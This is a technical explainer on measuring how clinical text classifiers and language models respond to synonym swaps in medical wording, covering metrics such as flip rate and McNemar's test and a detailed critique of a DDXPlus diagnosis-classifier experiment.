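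Each replacement then has to fit its sentence. "Epigastric" is an adjective and "upper abdomen" is a noun phrase, so it's safer to swap whole phrases, such as "epigastric pain" for "pain in the upper abdomen". Simple search and replace also breaks up compound names. Gallifant and colleagues found that it turned the antibiotic combination "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", which is half brand name and half generic. It also inserted brand names for skin products in cases where the patient was receiving the drug into a vein. Longer synonyms can push a text over a model's input limit, which was 512 tokens for Sadi and colleagues' models, and the last symptoms may then be cut off.

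Negation and side of the body need their own rules. "Afebrile" means "without fever", so its replacement has to keep the "without". Sadi and colleagues kept the side when they expanded the dataset's label "hypochondrium(R)", the area under the right ribs, to "right hypochondrium" or "right side of the upper abdomen". Dropping "right" would have removed a clue that points to the gallbladder or liver. Even careful programs make substitution mistakes. When Yan and colleagues checked 30 renamed examples of each type by hand, the substitution was correct in 96.7% of those with organisations or places and 86.7% of those with people.

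Negating a finding is a useful companion to a synonym swap. Moradi and colleagues, for example, changed "developed hypotension" to "did not develop hypotension" and corrected the label where necessary. A model that diagnoses every patient with influenza gets a perfect score on an invariance test because its answer never changes after a synonym swap, but it fails when a negation should change the answer.

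Exam questions also have medical terms in their answer options, so the researcher has to decide whether to swap those too. Suppose a question mentions a patient who takes ibuprofen, and "ibuprofen" is also an answer option. If the researcher writes "Advil" only in the question, the model has to link Advil to ibuprofen. If "Advil" appears in both places, the model can match the words and needs only information about what Advil does. Gallifant and colleagues swapped terms in both the questions and the options. This choice doesn't arise for a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses, because the names of its labels aren't part of its input.

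### Swapped training data and unseen synonyms

Researchers can swap terms in the test data, the training data or both. Two training sets and two test sets give four combinations, and a fifth uses synonyms that the training swaps did not include:

| Training data | Test data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| Original | Swapped | How well the model copes with names it may not have met in the labelled cases |
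| Partly swapped | Original | Whether term diversification harms ordinary performance |
| Partly swapped | Swapped, with the same synonyms as in training | Whether the model has learned the names it was shown |
| Partly swapped | Swapped, with synonyms absent from the training swaps | Whether learning some names helps with others |

Araujo and colleagues reported scores for the first four cells for finding disease and chemical names. For BioBERT on one set of disease names, F1 was 0.863 on the original test set and 0.366 on the swapped one. Training on original and synonym-swapped sentences together lowered the original score by 2.3 points, to 0.840, and raised the swapped score by 45.3 points, to 0.819.

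The second model could have improved without learning to recognize synonyms in general. The same program chose the replacements for both the training and the test sentences, so the model could have learned many of the test names directly. The combined training set was also larger than the original one, and the extra examples may explain part of the gain. A fair comparison would train both models on the same number of examples.

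The fifth cell can separate generalisation from learning a longer word list. Suppose two diagnosis models trained on cases with "epigastric pain", some of which the researcher had changed to "pain in the upper abdomen". One model only added the second phrase to its cues for pancreatitis, while the other learned to treat different names for this area alike. Both do equally well in the third and fourth cells. The test case in the fifth cell describes "pain in the pit of the stomach", which was not in either model's training data. The first model has no cue to use, but the second can still give the right diagnosis.

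Work on finding medical names in text offers precedents for this split. *Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Dictionary-based Synonym Generalization* (2023) uses the term "synonym generalization problem" for the difficulty of recognising synonyms missing from a given dictionary. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (2021) divides the names in existing test sets into names a model could have memorised, new synonyms for concepts in the training data, and names for new concepts. It found that the usual scores overestimated the best models, which struggled with names of an unfamiliar form.

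To build the fifth cell, the researcher divides each concept's synonyms into a training list and a test list before making any swaps. The test synonyms must not appear in the unedited training texts either, and they should look different from the training synonyms. "Epigastrium" would be a poor test for a model trained on "epigastric", because the two words may share a token.

Even then, a high score in the fifth cell doesn't show that learning some names helped with others, because the model may have learned the unseen synonyms in pretraining. The researcher has to give the same test to the model trained only on original texts. In an invented example, that model correctly diagnoses 80% of cases with unseen synonyms. If the model with diversified training gets 81% right, it has gained almost nothing beyond the names on its training list. If it gets 90% right, learning those names has helped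 with others.

Ming and colleagues' experiment partly follows this logic. They replaced some of the vocabulary in their training texts with category markers. In their hardest test, they instead substituted the names of different diseases and drugs, and added random deletions and other noise. The model could not have learned those substitutions from the markers. With markers in half of the training texts, F1 over all labels stayed at 0.668 on the original articles and rose from 0.573 to 0.601 on the edited ones. This method can't be applied directly to a diagnosis model, because hiding the symptoms would remove the evidence needed for a diagnosis.

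Researchers seldom control the training data of a prompted large language model. They can compare original and swapped test cases, but they can't be certain which synonyms the model has never seen.

### Measuring the change

Let $x_i$ be the original text of case $i$, $x'_i$ the text after the swap, $y_i$ the correct diagnosis and $f(x)$ the model's answer to a text. The expression $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ cases, the drop in accuracy is

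$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = y_i\} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'_i) = y_i\}$$

If a case can have several correct diagnoses, researchers usually compare F1 scores instead, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall:

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{original}} - F_1^{\text{swapped}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Some papers report how many points the score dropped, and others report the drop as a percentage of the original score. BioBERT's fall from 0.863 to 0.366 is a drop of 49.7 points, or 58%. Araujo and colleagues use percentages, so their figures look larger than the same drops would in points.

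The flip rate ignores the correct diagnosis and counts every answer that changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\}$$

When each case has a set of variants $V_i$, which includes the original, worst-case accuracy counts a case as correct only if the model is right on all of them:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{v \in V_i} \mathbf{1}\{f(v) = y_i\}$$

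*What's in a Name?* also reports stability, the share of texts for which the prediction never changes. Stability was 86.8% for comparing sentences and 12.9% for working out who is who. It can differ a lot from worst-case accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every variant is perfectly stable.

All of these measures miss changes that don't alter the final answer. Suppose that a classifier includes a disease in its list when the probability is at least 0.5. A swap that lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the list, while one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.55 does not, although the second effect is much larger. The average change in confidence captures both:

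$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| p(y_i \mid x'_i) - p(y_i \mid x_i) \right|$$

Without the absolute value, increases and decreases would cancel out. The signed average is also worth reporting because it shows whether the new wording lowers the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis overall.

Confidence is harder to measure in a large language model. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models give up a diagnosis when a patient disagrees, asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models rated nearly every leading diagnosis 4 or 5, which left little room to detect a change, so the study repeated the analysis for six models using the probabilities they assigned to their tokens.

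An invented example shows how the main measures fit together. A model diagnoses 1,000 patients, first from the original texts and then from the swapped ones:

| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the swap | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong before the swap | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, but the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right for 70 patients, or 7%, which is more than twice the drop in accuracy. The flip rate, which counts any change in diagnosis, is at least 7% and could be as high as 15%, because the model may have exchanged one wrong diagnosis for another in some or all of the 80 cases it got wrong both times.

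The share of correct answers that become wrong after the swap is also useful. Here it is 50 of 900, or 5.6%. Ming and colleagues call this the attack success rate. In their hardest test, the original classifier lost 25.4% of the labels it had previously assigned correctly, although its F1 fell by only 0.095.

McNemar's test estimates whether a drop in accuracy could be chance. It uses only the patients whose result changed, because the other 930 don't favour either wording. With $b$ changes from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

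$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(50 - 20)^2}{50 + 20} = \frac{900}{70} \approx 12.9$$

If the swap had no effect on accuracy, each of the 70 changed answers would be as likely to become right as to become wrong. A statistic of 12.9 or more would then occur about 3 times in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points. A test that treated the two sets of answers as coming from different patients would be much weaker, giving a probability of about 4 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. When few answers change, researchers should use the exact version of McNemar's test, as Manoranjan and colleagues did, because the formula above is an approximation.

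McNemar's test can't show that wording has no effect. If the swap had made 35 correct diagnoses wrong and 35 wrong diagnoses correct, accuracy would not have changed and the statistic would be zero, even though the wording had changed the diagnosis for at least 70 patients.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent. Treating five variants of each of 1,000 cases as 5,000 separate patients makes the result look more certain than it is. One solution is to average each patient's results before running the test.

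Many large language models choose tokens partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same text. Researchers should run the original text more than once and measure how often the answer changes without a swap. If it changes in 5% of cases, most of a 7% flip rate after a swap could be random variation. Manoranjan and colleagues ran every conversation five times to allow for this variation.

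### Matching free-text diagnoses

All the formulas above depend on deciding whether two answers give the same diagnosis. That's easy for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but a large language model may write "heart attack" in one answer and "acute myocardial infarction" in the next, and a program that compares the strings will count that as a change.

Measured accuracy can be much higher when answers are scored by meaning instead of exact wording. In *NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a diagnosis support system for places with few medical resources, a language model's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 2.4% of 500 cases when scored by exact wording and in 41.8% when scored by meaning. Counting the model's top five diagnoses, the figures were 6.6% and 75.2%.

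Exact matching is a particular problem for swap tests. If the edited text contains "heart attack" where the original had "myocardial infarction", the model may well use the same expression in its diagnosis. Exact matching then counts the new wording as a changed diagnosis, which raises the flip rate even though the diagnosis is the same. This error affects the swapped texts more than the originals, so it doesn't cancel out when the two are compared.

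Manoranjan and colleagues deal with this in two steps. First, a program tries to link each diagnosis to a UMLS concept. It accepts only links that score above 0.85, because weaker ones can lead to a broader or different concept. Two diagnoses count as the same if they link to the same concept. For names that don't link, they use CODER, an encoder trained on UMLS synonyms, and count two names as the same if the distance between their vectors (one minus the cosine similarity) is below 0.15.

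The second step is necessary because UMLS lacks many long, specific names. For example, it has no entry for "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species", but CODER places this very close to "Fusobacterium pyogenic hepatic abscesses", at a distance of 0.037. Comparing unlinked names as plain text would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's measured rate of changed diagnoses by 22.2 points on one of the two datasets. For most other models, the difference was at most 2.6 points. A poor matching rule can therefore change which model looks more stable.

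Both steps produce errors. UMLS sometimes files synonyms, such as "cardiac ultrasound" and "echocardiography", under separate concepts. In *Impact of translation on biomedical information extraction from real-life clinical notes* (2023), a physician reviewed 100 apparent errors from each of two programs that match terms to UMLS concepts. The program had found a synonym with a different identifier in 24% of cases for one program and 39% for the other, CODER. A strict concept match would count such pairs as changed diagnoses.

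CODER has the opposite problem as well. It puts carpal tunnel syndrome and cubital tunnel syndrome, which affect different nerves, at a distance of 0.115. It puts "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" further apart, at 0.148, so no threshold can accept the synonyms and reject the other pair. Some encoders do much worse. BioBERT places "influenza" and "flu" further apart than any of the six pairs of similar but different diseases that Manoranjan and colleagues tried. So a scoring program can rely on vocabulary just as a diagnosis model can, and researchers need to check a sample of its decisions by hand, especially those close to the threshold.

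## A diagnosis classifier trained with and without varied medical terms

In August 2024, Sadi and colleagues published the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a diagnosis classifier relies on vocabulary. They trained four encoders on descriptions of synthetic patients, once with the original texts and once with medical terms swapped in some texts and others paraphrased. Both versions did equally well on held-out patients, but on 100 rewritten cases the models trained on the varied texts scored 3 to 8 points higher. The researchers concluded that their changes had made the models generalise better. That is probably right, but it is much less certain that swapping medical terms contributed to the improvement.

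### Synthetic patients with one name for each finding

The patients come from the DDXPlus dataset. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, created it because no public dataset paired patients' symptoms with a *differential diagnosis*, the list of plausible diseases that a doctor considers before tests narrow it down. They started from a private medical knowledge base, compiled from over 20,000 papers, which records how likely each disease is to cause each symptom. It covers 440 diseases, and DDXPlus uses the 49 that belong to one group of complaints: cough, sore throat and breathing problems. A program then generated the patients in four steps:

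1. It draws an age and a sex from census data for New York State, and sometimes adds a recent trip abroad.
2. It draws a disease, according to how common the disease is in such people. The researchers raised the rates of very rare diseases to 10% so that they would appear at all.
3. It draws symptoms and medical history that fit the disease. The average patient has ten symptoms and three or four items of history.
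4. It passes everything to a commercial rule-based diagnosis system, which returns a list of diseases with a score for each. If the list lacks the disease from step 2, the program discards the patient.

One published example is a 43-year-old man having a panic attack. He has palpitations, nausea and pain in five places, including "hypochondrium(R)" and "hypochondrium(L)", the areas under the right and left ribs. His differential diagnosis lists 19 diseases, with panic attack first at 9.4%. The true disease doesn't always come first. For a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, the list starts with unstable angina at 26% and ends with collapsed lung at 6%.

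Each patient starts as a set of coded answers to 223 questions, 110 about symptoms and 113 about medical history. Most are yes-or-no questions, but the one about pain location allows up to five answers from a fixed list. To turn these into text, Sadi and colleagues wrote a first-person sentence template for the questions and filled in the answers. The code for their online demonstration, by adnan-sadi, gives the format: an introductory line, the patient's sex and age, a list of medical history and a list of symptoms. The template inserts the dataset's labels unchanged, so it produces sentences such as "I feel pain in my tonsil(R)" and "I feel pain in my back of head".

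This way of making texts suits a swap test because the diagnosis system produced its list from coded answers before any sentence existed. Swapping one exact synonym for another therefore can't change the correct list.

It also gives every body part only one name, so training never requires the model to learn another. In principle, a classifier could treat each template sentence as an arbitrary code and still score almost perfectly, because the descriptions of held-out patients use the same sentences. High scores are normal on this dataset. *DDxT* (2023), for example, reports an F1 of 0.947 for a model that receives all of a patient's evidence and generates the differential. A rule-based system produced the dataset's differentials from the same evidence, so there are regular patterns to learn.

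### From "hypochondrium(R)" to "right side of the upper abdomen"

Term diversification was meant to give body parts more than one name. For each anatomical term they selected, Sadi and colleagues collected one to four synonyms or parent concepts from SNOMED CT, and a doctor checked them.

For example, "Hypochondrium(R)" becomes "right hypochondrium" or the more general "right side of the upper abdomen", while the patient's list of diseases stays the same.

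The replacement "right hypochondrium" keeps the rare word, so the tokenizer still produces the same or similar fragments, and the model only has to learn another way of writing the side. "Right side of the upper abdomen" shares no words with the original label. The number of swaps therefore overstates how much new vocabulary the model was trained on.

The parent concepts add another complication because they supply broader terms. In DDXPlus, "epigastric", "hypochondrium(R)" and "hypochondrium(L)" are separate answers to the question about pain location, and the diagnosis system can treat them differently. "Upper abdomen" covers all three. If it replaces "epigastric" and the list of diseases stays the same, the model learns to give a vague description the diagnosis of a precise one. The harm is probably small here, since most patients have many other symptoms. But a model that gives the same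 answer after such a swap may have learned the equivalent name or may be ignoring the detail.

Some evidence suggests that large language models also handle local detail badly in DDXPlus cases. For *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), five medical reviewers judged 130 strong interactions between pieces of evidence in the models' diagnoses. They accepted 111, called 8 questionable and rejected 11. The rejected ones mostly involved absent findings or findings about one part of the body that the model had applied too broadly. A test that uses broader terms could miss this second error, or even reward it.

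Sadi and colleagues used 1,000 training patients for each disease except Ebola and bronchiolitis, which had only 718 and 261, for a total of 47,979. They swapped terms in a random 15% of the texts, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase sentences in another 15% (about 7,200 patients each) and left the other 70% unchanged. They trained the comparison models on the same patients' original texts.

Both versions had the same number of texts, unlike in Araujo and colleagues' experiment, so any benefit has to come from the modifications. However, fewer than 15% of the texts may actually have been changed, because some patients have none of the terms to be swapped. For example, one DDXPlus patient with allergic sinusitis has only an itchy nose or throat, itchy eyes, a blocked nose and a cough.

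### Results on held-out and rewritten cases

The four encoders were all established models by 2024:

- BERT, with about 110 million weights.
- DistilBERT, a compressed version with about 66 million.
- RoBERTa, which has a similar design to BERT and improved pretraining.
- Bio-Discharge Summary BERT, which has further pretraining on biomedical text and hospital discharge summaries. "Clinical BERT" below refers to this model.

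Each model gives every disease its own probability, and the predicted differential consists of the diseases that reach 0.5. Sadi and colleagues calculated precision, recall and F1 for each patient and averaged them. They also reported the *Hamming loss*, the share of all yes-or-no decisions about diseases that are wrong. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when disease $j$ belongs on patient $i$'s list and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the model's decision, the loss over $n$ patients is

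$$\text{Hamming loss} = \frac{1}{49\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{49} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_{ij} \neq y_{ij}\}$$

On the 4,836 held-out patients, all eight models had F1 scores between 97.0% and 97.4%. Varying the training texts changed F1 by at most 0.13 points, so this test alone would suggest little benefit from it. BERT trained on the original texts had the lowest Hamming loss, 0.82%, or about 0.4 wrong decisions per patient. Every model listed the true disease for at least 99.7% of patients.

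Sadi and colleagues then wrote 100 new cases with a doctor's help, using DDXPlus test patients as a starting point and including at least two cases of each disease. The table gives each score in percent, first with original training and then with varied training:

| Encoder | F1 | Precision | Recall | Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.66 → 69.95 | 67.27 → 69.54 | 72.72 → 78.54 | 13.18 → 10.76 |
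| DistilBERT | 61.14 → 68.81 | 72.75 → 72.44 | 61.32 → 72.78 | 12.12 → 10.16 |
| RoBERTa | 65.32 → 68.42 | 70.63 → 68.54 | 69.54 → 74.80 | 11.18 → 10.18 |
| Clinical BERT | 64.70 → 70.11 | 71.72 → 71.48 | 69.58 → 77.13 | 11.55 → 10.55 |

Varied training raised F1 for all four encoders, by between 3.1 and 7.7 points. For BERT, wrong decisions fell from about 6.5 to 5.3 per patient. With original training, F1 was 32 to 36 points lower on the rewritten cases than on the held-out ones, and varied training recovered only between a tenth and a fifth of that gap.

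The models did better at including the true disease than at reproducing the whole list. BERT with varied training listed the true disease in 89 of the 100 cases, the best result at the usual threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the same model listed it in 95 cases, and DistilBERT with varied training came second with 91. At 0.95, the best model listed it in 75.

Two further tests changed the held-out texts automatically. In one, the researchers put typing errors into half of the sentences about symptoms and history. The errors lowered F1 by 3 to 4 points for the models with original training, and the models with varied training scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than those models. The test introduced no synonyms, so varied training seems to help a little with unfamiliar strings in general, but this effect is far too small to explain the gain on the rewritten cases by itself.

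In the other test, deleting between half and all of each patient's medical history lowered performance by less than one point. The models evidently rely mostly on the symptoms, which contain most of the anatomical terms. If the names of body parts matter to these models at all, this test gives no reason to expect a small effect.

### Other explanations for the gain

The rewritten cases differ from the training texts in at least six ways. Sadi and colleagues wrote them in the third person, as a doctor or nurse would, and as paragraphs instead of lists. They added symptoms that don't normally occur in the training data, combined several findings in one sentence and removed repetition. They also often replaced complex medical terms with simpler phrases, which is the only term swap among these changes.

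Any of the other differences could lower a score. For instance, one original text has a sentence about pain in the forehead and nose, then another about the pain radiating to the forehead and nose. The rewritten cases leave out such repetition because a reader can infer it. But a model trained only on cases with both sentences may become less confident when one is missing, even if it interprets every word correctly. Layout may matter too, since adnan-sadi's demonstration includes advice to enter symptoms and history as a list "for best results".

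It is also impossible to tell which training change helped. Let $F_0$ be a model's F1 with original training, $F_T$ with term swaps only, $F_P$ with paraphrases only and $F_{TP}$ with both. The gain from using both is

$$F_{TP} - F_0 = (F_T - F_0) + (F_P - F_0) + I$$

where $I$ is the amount by which the combination does better or worse than the sum of its parts. For BERT, the left side is 6.29 points. Sadi and colleagues measured only $F_0$ and $F_{TP}$, so their results fit any division of those 6.29 points, including one in which term swaps contributed nothing.

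The paraphrases may have had more effect than the term swaps. Term swaps change only sentences that name certain body parts, so they leave a DDXPlus sentence such as "I have noticed a high pitched sound when breathing in" as it is, whereas a paraphrase can change it. Both training sets consisted of first-person lists, so neither version had practice with third-person paragraphs. Still, a model that had learned to depend less on exact template sentences would have an advantage with any kind of rewriting.

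The results for clinical BERT weakly support the same conclusion. Its pretraining included far more medical language than BERT's, yet with original training it lost 32.7 points on the rewritten cases, compared with BERT's 33.8. Clinical pretraining might have helped more if unfamiliar medical names had caused most of the loss. But many of the new expressions were simpler than the originals, and a model may not learn simpler expressions well from discharge summaries.

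#### Recall and the fixed threshold

Most of the gain is in recall, which rose by 5 to 11 points. Precision rose only for BERT and fell slightly for the other three models. A model can increase its recall by listing more diseases, so the gain may partly reflect higher confidence. Suppose pneumonia belongs on a patient's list. One model gives it a probability of 0.45 and another gives it 0.55, and both rank it above every disease that doesn't belong. Only the second model lists pneumonia, but with a slightly lower threshold the first would too.

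Sadi and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 on the rewritten cases raised the F1 of BERT with varied training, because recall rose more than precision fell. They show this comparison only for that model, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if each version used its own best threshold.

Hamming loss fell for all four encoders, which is evidence that the models did more than list additional diseases. The measure counts a wrongly listed disease and a missed one equally, so the models corrected more errors than they introduced. A change in confidence could still explain the fall. If the original models were underconfident about unfamiliar texts, diseases they rated at 0.4 might belong on the list more than half the time, and a lower threshold would also have reduced their Hamming loss. BERT gives the strongest evidence of a real improvement because its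 precision and recall both rose, which a lower threshold alone is unlikely to cause.

DistilBERT is a more doubtful case because, although it had the largest gain in F1, both versions placed the true disease among their top five in 75 of the 100 cases. On the held-out patients, both did so 77% of the time. So neither the rewriting nor the varied training made much difference to this measure. The measure is rough, though, because training treats every disease on a patient's list as equally correct and doesn't specifically teach the models to rank the true one first.

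#### Labels and chance

Adding a symptom to a case can change which diseases belong in its differential, so the original label may no longer be correct. If a rewritten case kept the differential of the DDXPlus patient it was based on, a model that responded sensibly to the new symptom would lose points. This would affect both versions of a model, but not necessarily by the same amount.

The test set is also small. Suppose that the difference in F1 between the two versions varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error over 100 patients is then

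$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{100}} = 2 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either side of the measured gain. Under this assumption, BERT's gain of 6.3 points would be hard to explain by chance, while RoBERTa's gain of 3.1 could be a fluke. This calculation covers only the choice of patients. Training also involves randomness, and Sadi and colleagues trained each version of each encoder once.

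All four encoders improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But they used the same 100 cases and modified training texts, so the four results are not independent.

The study supports two conclusions fairly well. Classifiers trained on one set of templates did much worse when people rewrote the cases, and their held-out scores did not reveal this weakness. Term swaps and paraphrases together probably reduced the drop, with almost no loss in ordinary performance. The study leaves open whether the classifiers relied on particular anatomical names, and whether learning other names for body parts made them better at diagnosis.

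### Runs that would isolate vocabulary

Sadi and colleagues do not appear to have published a follow-up. A later experiment with eye diseases tested varied wording more cleanly, although it used paraphrases instead of term swaps. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 0.8 billion weights to choose between given answers, which makes it a kind of classifier. The model applied published grading systems to written notes, for example to judge the severity of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina.

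As in DDXPlus, the clinical facts came before the text. A program chose the findings and calculated the correct grade from them, and a large language model then wrote a note. The researchers checked each note by having a language model, in a separate call, recover the findings from it. They kept only notes for which the model recovered every finding exactly, and they checked paraphrases the same way.

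They trained one version on standard notes and another on the same notes plus one paraphrase of each. For comparison, they also tested a general language model with 27 billion weights and a commercial model called Jev 1.13, neither of which had trained on the task. The table gives accuracy in percent on roughly 1,800 to 1,900 questions per row:

| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained with paraphrases | General model | Jev 1.13 |
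|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 99.9 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Paraphrased by the language model used in training | 83.0 | 99.5 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Paraphrased by a different language model | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 92.0 |

The two comparison models lost at most 4 points of accuracy on the paraphrased notes, so the new wording had not made the cases much harder to understand. The model trained only on standard notes lost 17 and 22 points, which must be mostly because it depended on the standard wording. Adding paraphrases to the training data removed nearly all of this loss, even when a different language model had written the test notes.

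Sadi and colleagues' study has no such comparison. If a model never trained on DDXPlus had also done much worse on the 100 rewritten cases, that would have meant the cases themselves were harder. Liu and colleagues' experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of medical terms, because a paraphrase can change terms and sentence structure together, and the version with paraphrases also had more training texts.

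To isolate vocabulary in the DDXPlus experiment, researchers would need to add four things:

- *Separate training runs.* Each encoder needs a version with term swaps only and one with paraphrases only, as well as the two that exist. The paraphrasing program has to leave anatomical terms alone, since GPT-3.5 may otherwise introduce synonyms of its own. Several runs of each version would show how much scores vary by chance.
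- *A test that changes only the terms.* The held-out texts would keep the first person, the list and every other word. Exact synonyms and broader terms need separate scores, and some synonyms should be absent from training.
- *Tests of the other changes, one at a time.* One version of the test set would change only the grammatical person, another only the layout, and so on.
- *A fair choice of threshold.* The researchers would choose the best threshold for each model on a separate set of rewritten cases, or use a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

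Much of this is easy to automate because templates produced the original texts. For example, replacing "I feel pain in my" with "The patient feels pain in the" would put that sentence into the third person for every held-out patient who has it. Sadi and colleagues wrote their 100 cases by hand because a program could not systematically make such a wide range of changes. Using 4,836 cases would make the random error from the choice of patients about seven times smaller.

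In an invented example, BERT trains on the original texts, and swapping in exact synonyms it didn't see in training changes its differential for 20% of patients. That rate falls to 8% when BERT trains with term swaps only, and stays at 20% when it trains with paraphrases only. This would be good evidence that learning some names for body parts had helped the model with others. If both kinds of training reduced the rate to 8%, the better explanation would be that the model had become more tolerant of new wording in general. If the rate were only 1% to begin with, the names of body parts could hardly have caused the large drop on the rewritten cases.

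Measuring the starting flip rate doesn't require any new training. The demonstration code loads all eight models and lists the probabilities of all 49 diseases if the user sets the threshold to zero. Anyone with access to the models could enter a case with "tonsil(R)", enter it again with "right tonsil", and compare the two lists.

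## Synonym swaps in other clinical text classifiers

The DDXPlus experiment changed medical terms and whole sentences together, so it can't show how large the effect of synonyms alone is. Studies of other clinical text classifiers give a better estimate, but researchers have used swaps to measure how well a model handles ordinary variation, to find the wording that causes the most errors, or to produce extra training data. The results aren't interchangeable, because a model that handles most synonyms well can still fail on the worst one, and extra training texts can raise a score for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

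Most of these studies date from 2020 to 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. They tested encoders of about BERT's size and some older networks. But research on small classifiers has continued, and work from 2026 shows how the methods have changed.

### Ordinary variation in clinical text

Moradi and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind in 2021, with three models pretrained on hospital notes. ClinicalBERT has BERT's design. ClinicalXLNet learned to predict words in many different orders, and ClinicalELMo, an older design, builds its representation of a word from the letters. The researchers fine-tuned each model for four tasks:

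- *Trial details*: marking the phrases in trial abstracts that describe patients, treatments and outcomes.
- *Relations*: identifying how a medical problem and a treatment or test in a patient report are related.
- *Inference*: deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
- *Similarity*: rating how close two clinical sentences are in meaning.

The table gives the original scores on a scale of 0 to 100, then the points lost after at most one change per text. The scores are F1 for the first two tasks, accuracy for inference, and correlation with the reference ratings for similarity. "Character noise" is the average loss over seven kinds of edit, such as deleting a letter.

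| Task | Model | Original score | Synonym | Phrase to abbreviation | Abbreviation to phrase | Character noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial details | ClinicalBERT | 73.6 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| | ClinicalXLNet | 77.7 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| | ClinicalELMo | 69.4 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Relations | ClinicalBERT | 73.2 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| | ClinicalXLNet | 74.1 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
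| | ClinicalELMo | 69.5 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Inference | ClinicalBERT | 82.4 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| | ClinicalXLNet | 85.1 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| | ClinicalELMo | 78.5 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Similarity | ClinicalBERT | 83.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| | ClinicalXLNet | 85.9 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| | ClinicalELMo | 77.4 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

In every task, synonym swaps reduced ClinicalBERT's performance the least, which the researchers attributed to its larger pretraining corpora. On the relation and inference tasks, synonyms reduced its performance less than misspellings did. The other two models always lost more performance with synonyms than with misspellings.

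In all twelve rows, abbreviating a phrase lowered performance more than expanding an abbreviation did, as one would expect if the ambiguity of abbreviations matters. In one example, ClinicalBERT correctly rated the similarity of two sentences about shortness of breath and chest pain at 4.5 out of 5, but its rating fell to 3 when the phrases were replaced with "SOB" and "CP".

The abbreviation results are more reliable than the synonym results. Ten people with medical training judged a sample of the edited texts. By majority vote, 87% of the safer edits, such as abbreviations and misspellings, kept their meaning, compared with only 30% of the riskier edits. The riskier group included synonyms but also negation, which is supposed to change the meaning, so the figure for synonyms alone could be much higher.

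The synonym scores also come from only 200 hand-checked texts per dataset. For an accuracy of about 80%, the 95% margin of error with 200 texts is roughly 5.5 points, which is larger than ClinicalBERT's 4.5-point loss on inference. The original score comes from the full test set of 1,422 sentence pairs, so some of the loss could be due to which pairs were among the 200.

A newer approach is to test many variants of each text. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) describes a test with 100 variants per example, each with one or two edits, for 30 examples with BERT and 20 with a large language model. An example earns a certificate only if a lower confidence bound on the share of unchanged answers is high enough. The bar is strict. If the significance level is 5%, the bound has to reach 0.95. When all 100 answers stay the same, it is

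$$0.025^{1/100} \approx 0.964$$

and the example passes. A single changed answer lowers the bound to about 0.946, and the example fails. Since the edits mix synonyms and abbreviations with scanning errors and inserted tokens, a failure doesn't show that synonyms were the cause.

### Synonyms compared with different concepts

A drop in score after a supposed synonym swap may come from the new wording or from a change in meaning. Ming and colleagues separated these causes in their 2026 study of article-type classifiers. They replaced some terms with UMLS synonyms in one test set, and replaced the same share of terms with different concepts of the same type in another. Any larger drop on the second set must come mostly from the change of concept.

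Every classifier tested lost more F1 when terms were replaced with different concepts than with synonyms, and the losses grew as a larger share of terms was replaced. Synonyms also lowered F1, even though they should not have changed the topic or type of article. So the classifiers depended somewhat on wording, though more on topic.

The detailed results come from the hardest test, which used different concepts throughout and random noise. The original classifier's F1 for randomised trials in humans fell by 0.192, while the label for cohort studies was among the most stable. Over all labels, recall fell by 0.145 and precision by 0.028, so the classifier mainly missed more correct labels and didn't assign many more wrong ones.

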